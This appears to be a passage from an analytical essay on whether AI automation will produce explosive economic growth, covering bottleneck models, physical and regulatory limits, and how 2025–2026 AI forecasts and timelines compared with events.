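In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) explain why automation might not raise growth much. The economist William Baumol noticed that when one industry becomes far more productive, as farming did, its products get cheap and its share of the economy shrinks. Spending moves to whatever has not improved, so growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

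A single project works the same way. Suppose a product takes 100 days to develop, and 30 of those days are spent on something no intelligence can speed up, such as waiting to see whether a material corrodes.

| How much faster AI makes the other 70 days | Total time | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 65 days | 1.5-fold |
| 10 times | 37 days | 2.7-fold |
| 100 times | 30.7 days | 3.26-fold |
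| Without limit | 30 days | 3.33-fold |

Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, and even AI a million times faster could do no better than the last row. A project can go ten times as fast, fitting a century of work into a decade, only if the slow part takes up less than a tenth of the original time. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of the tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

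The limit of 3.3 applies to how soon one project finishes. A company with enough money and laboratories could still run a hundred projects at once. If the slow part is human work rather than waiting, people whose tasks have been automated can help with it.

A formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper shows how much this can matter. If a fraction f of tasks stays with people and machines do unlimited amounts of the rest, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ, as before, measures how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, an economy with 30% of its tasks left to people gains 3.3-fold, as in the table. When σ is 0.5, it gains 11-fold. At 0.87, the top of a range that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, the gain is about 10,000-fold. So we can't conclude much from the existence of bottlenecks until someone has measured how tight they are.

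How quickly the gain arrives also matters. An 11-fold gain within nine years would count as explosive growth, while the same gain over 50 years would average about 5% a year.

### Whether the last tasks ever go

Aghion and colleagues describe an economy that automates almost everything and still grows steadily. Each year it automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so some are always left. At 5% a year, about 8% of tasks remain after 50 years and 0.6% after 100. Those few tasks become so valuable that workers keep roughly two-thirds of all income, though they have less and less to do.

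Erdil and Besiroglu get the opposite result from a small change. They assume the economy automates 1% of the original tasks every year, so it eventually automates all of them. Growth is slow for decades and then extremely fast at the end, when the final bottlenecks disappear. Both results follow from tasks depending on one another, and they differ because automation finishes only in Erdil and Besiroglu's version.

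In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that better machines have raised American productivity since 1950 mainly when people found new tasks for them. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. When they project past patterns forward, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a more extreme projection, where AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060.

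These results are preliminary, and they rely on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic", since they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period. Past automation may also be a poor guide to AI that can do any task a person can. Still, the results are a useful reason to doubt that growth must jump as soon as AI becomes very capable, because even in the extreme version, growth explodes only once the last tasks are automated.

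### A network of industries

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) connect the software loop to the rest of the economy. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers.

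An invented example shows why the connections matter. Suppose a 1% gain in software leads, in the next round, to a 0.6% gain in software and a 0.5% gain in chips. Suppose also that a 1% gain in chips leads to a 0.5% gain in both. The table shows the gains in each round after software first improves by 1%.

| Round | Software, with no link to chips | Software, linked to chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
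| Start | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.36% | 0.61% | 0.55% |
| 3 | 0.22% | 0.64% | 0.58% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.92% | 0.83% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 1.53% | 1.38% |

Neither sector could sustain itself, because 0.6 and 0.5 are both below 1. Together they can, because each keeps restarting the other.

The paper adds a second, economic loop in which higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive if this loop and the technological one are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. An r below 1 for software, which the evidence allows, would therefore not rule out an explosion in the wider economy. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and just 5% of research tasks elsewhere, and the model reaches infinity within six years.

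Unautomated tasks slow the process in this model too, but Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that these bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Aghion and colleagues' economy does not meet that condition. The model's six-year timeline is also hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's date of 2060. The six-year simulation bases its pace on recent AI, while Jones and Tonetti's uses decades of ordinary automation, and nobody yet knows which is the better guide to industries outside software. Davidson and Houlden worked on both the six-year simulation and the earlier one of a software explosion, so those two are not independent.

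### Experiments, supplies, permission and demand

Outside the models, different physical industries have different bottlenecks. In medicine, experiments often slow progress. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, deliver it and inject it into one person at a time.

Supplies of energy and land would limit growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up land cover only 1.5% of the habitable surface. That leaves room for output to grow at least 100-fold, which would take nearly 18 years at 30% a year. How fast people could build is less certain. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, but no large economy has sustained 30%.

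Governments could also refuse to allow the robots. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption in risky work partly for this reason. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that refusal would last, and cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, but workers and machines kept getting out between the 1780s and the 1840s, and England eventually lifted the bans. Binder adds that any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. These arguments make a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against delays of ten or twenty years, which could be enough to turn an explosion into a fast but manageable boom.

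Demand is harder to judge. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so people would not run out of uses for goods soon. But they also want things that robots may not be able to supply, such as a human babysitter or a live singer, and a larger share of spending would go to those as goods got cheaper. Physical production could then double every year while measured economic output, which values goods at their falling prices, grew much more slowly. Binder avoids this problem by counting output in physical terms. His fastest-growing economy makes mostly machinery, materials and energy, which would be more than enough to transform a landscape or an army even if measured economic growth were low.

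### Proofs and prescriptions in 2026

By late 2026, digital progress was already far ahead of physical progress. AI had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians can use a proof as soon as a person or computer has checked it.

AI spread more slowly in medical prescribing and driving, where its mistakes can injure people and regulators grant permission in stages. If a stage lasts until an AI has treated a set number of patients, a smarter model will not finish it any sooner.

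Scrutiny also continues after a company gets permission to operate. The driverless taxi company Waymo has had to recall its software several times because of a few strange mistakes, even though its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

These cases support the bottleneck argument for the next few years, at least in work where errors can injure strangers. They are weaker evidence about factories with no people in them, where a robot's mistakes mostly cost its owner money. If an industrial explosion happens, it is more likely to begin in places like these than in hospitals or on public roads.

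Even if growth stayed slow, the world would become unfamiliar in some ways. Charles Jones notes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some dangers forward, since an attacker who breaks one link can stop the whole chain. An AI that excelled only at software could help an attacker cripple a financial system without making any factory more productive. If production did start doubling every year, a country two years ahead of its rival would make four times as much, including weapons, and would need very few of its own citizens to do the work.

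## Have forecasts been too tame?

From early 2025 to late 2026, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, while the wider economy changed about as little as they expected. Mainstream dates for advanced AI therefore look too late. But hardly any of the forecasts scored so far concern the strangeness claim, which is about how unfamiliar the world becomes.

### Eighteen months of surprises

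The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against events. He looked at forecasts by the general public, AI researchers, the heads of AI companies, himself and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company heads were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

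The table starts with AI's performance on tests and ends with its effects on the economy.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
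| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Economic output and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

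Forecasters missed by decades on mathematics, by months on revenue, and not at all on output and employment.

Todd's August 2025 forecast for FrontierMath predicted faster progress than most. He expected models to reach 97% in 2030, and they came within three points of that more than three years early. He blames two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he often assumed a pace about halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 10% to 20% in a year, adding ten points a year gives a forecast of 40% after two more years, while doubling the score each year gives 80%.

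Mathematics was the biggest surprise. The 2054 date is the median answer from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. In the later and less cautious *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted what happened, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

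The faster trend after 2024 raised most of the numbers in the table, so several of these misses may reflect one mistake. But Todd's own estimate of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Eighteen months is also a short time, and many older forecasts were too bold. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, includes Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The site lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often optimists have been wrong. But the failures are a good reason not to assume that forecasters always expect too little.

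### A median of 2050

The median expert still expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) around the middle of the century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel that included AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

The institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, and defined it strictly. A commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

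The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. The experts' overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and about 20% by 2039.

The definition makes the date later. AI could do most office work, or take over AI research, and still not meet the definition because it lagged in one occupation. Panelists might also be slow to agree that AI had met it. So a median of 2050 for this milestone is compatible with a much earlier intelligence explosion.

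The panel's near-term forecasts are easier to check. Experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings. If time horizons doubled every four months, the rate Anthropic calculates, that would take under six months, so the experts' date implies a sharp slowdown.

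The same panel's forecasts are much less tame when the institute asks how important AI will be. The forecaster Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale" ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. For 2040, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The last two figures add up to a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by then. Superforecasters put that chance at 31.5%.

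This is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose, because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but the panel seems to think that AI could remake society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level also rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

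Economists may well expect less from AI than the AI scientists on the panel do, but the institute's summary gives one figure for all the experts. In Jones and Tonetti's main projection, American growth speeds up only a little, which fits level 8, electricity's level, much better than level 9.

### Dates that moved later, then sooner

People who expect an intelligence explosion have made some forecasts that were too tame and others that were too bold. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has left the clearest record, because it publishes its forecasts, grades them and explains why it changes them.

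Its best-known forecast is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). *AI 2027* describes AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027, and predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year but thought AI would probably take longer, though many readers took the date as a firm prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about a fifth of possible futures would be faster.

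The table shows the dates by which two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought there was a 50% chance that AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The forecasts made up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the earliest ones use slightly different definitions.

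| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025, partly because the group rebuilt its model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the earlier models had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the programming.

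Early results seemed to support the delay. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, for example, models scored 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, while the best real score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

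Then the forecast dates moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than the group expected. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to fully automate programming from three years to one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August, events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

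METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the biggest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4% under even their most aggressive model. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

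The group was too optimistic about programming scores in 2025 and too pessimistic about AI's effect on research in 2026. Nobody can yet say whether its main dates are wrong. The November revision depends heavily on one assessment, and outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind it. If Tadepalli is right that METR gave AI too much of the credit, some of the revision was a mistake. These swings are also a reason to treat any single date with caution. In August, Lifland's 80% range for when AI could replace a leading company's programmers ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

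Other forecasters now expect faster change too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also finds that many sceptics remain.

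Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon test how well company leaders forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the prediction precisely enough to score and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, Todd's finding that company heads have been only slightly too optimistic will look less convincing.

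### Late forecasts and tame forecasts

A forecast can have the wrong date and still describe the world accurately. Suppose two people in 2025 expect AI to become able to do a lawyer's work in 2050. One imagines ordinary law firms with cheaper paperwork, while the other imagines AI agents settling most disputes within minutes, so that hardly anyone goes to court. If the AI arrives in 2030, both dates were 20 years too late, but its early arrival is no evidence about who was right about its effect on the law.

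Todd's scores do give the strangeness claim some indirect support. If AI arrives decades earlier than expected, legislatures, schools and courts will have less time to adapt, so the pace of change is more likely to feel strange. Forecasters may also repeat Todd's mistake about doublings when they predict the number of AI workers or how much of the economy those workers will run. The record on mathematics also shows that a forecast that sounds absurd can come true quickly.

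But the forecasters who did so badly on mathematics were right about output and employment, as someone who thinks that invention runs far ahead of adoption would expect. Todd agreed with them about the economy, writing in 2025 that most of it would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". The forecasters' errors about AI therefore don't show that they will be wrong about society.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also say that anyone who warmed to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, a better model than anyone expected doesn't refute their view, which is about how society absorbs AI.

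The quiet economy of 2026 is not strong evidence for their view either, because people who expect an explosion didn't predict that AI would transform the economy by now. *AI 2027* places its takeoff in 2027, so the parts that people have graded so far describe a fairly ordinary world with better software.

Even so, two of the scenario's predictions about society can now be checked, and both were too dramatic. In the scenario, China's government had merged the country's AI projects and prioritized acquiring chips by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project found no sign of this in August. The scenario's biggest numerical error was its prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although the group suspects that it chose a poor survey question. Two predictions are too few to establish a pattern, but they are the closest thing to a direct test of the scenario's social forecasts.

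### How to forecast strangeness

Economic growth is the easiest measure. Forecasters could estimate the chance that world output will rise by more than 10% in any year before 2040, then check their forecasts against published statistics. But measured growth can understate physical change, so forecasters would also need questions about electricity generation or the number of working robots. If the economy grew slowly while AI took over managing the world, none of these measures would show that change.

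For that, forecasters need to know what share of decisions AI makes. Anthropic already tracks a similar figure for its own research, the share of work that staff supervise only at a high level. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate figures of this kind to estimate when AI could replace researchers. Governments could publish the share of benefit claims, prescriptions or planning applications that AI decides without a human check.

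Official responsibility can be misleading, though. Suppose officials sign off on 10,000 AI recommendations a month and change five. People formally made every decision, but the AI's recommendation stood in 99.95% of cases. The officials might have checked carefully and found little to correct, or they might have stopped reading. Auditors could find out by slipping in some clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials catch.

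Some changes would show up only in private life. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, and 68.4% of experts expected that ability to get worse. Repeated surveys of friendship and loneliness could test this forecast. Silver's scale is less useful here because it measures importance, and a technology can be extremely important while life stays recognizable. People may also need decades to judge whether AI ranks with electricity or agriculture.

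Scenarios can cover many kinds of change at once. Kokotajlo writes a detailed story, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, estimates their speed and adjusts the dates. At 75% of the scenario's pace, for instance, AI would fully automate programming in mid-2027. This method works well for checking whether a forecast was early or late, but it is less useful for checking whether it was too tame, because it assumes that the world is on the path the story describes.

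A better test would compare rival scenarios for the same year. Both sides could agree on 20 specific changes, such as AI agents owning property or most large companies having no human managers, and give each one a probability. Independent judges would later decide which had happened, scoring each change as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A standard penalty is the square of the gap between the probability and that score. If the mainstream side gives every change 5% and the other side gives every change 50%, the mainstream side does better if five or fewer happen and worse if more do.

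One such contest wouldn't settle much, since an intelligence explosion could bring about most of the changes together. The strangeness claim also applies only after an explosion, so forecasters would have to give separate probabilities for worlds with and without one, and they could score only one set. The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, nobody will find out how good those forecasts were.
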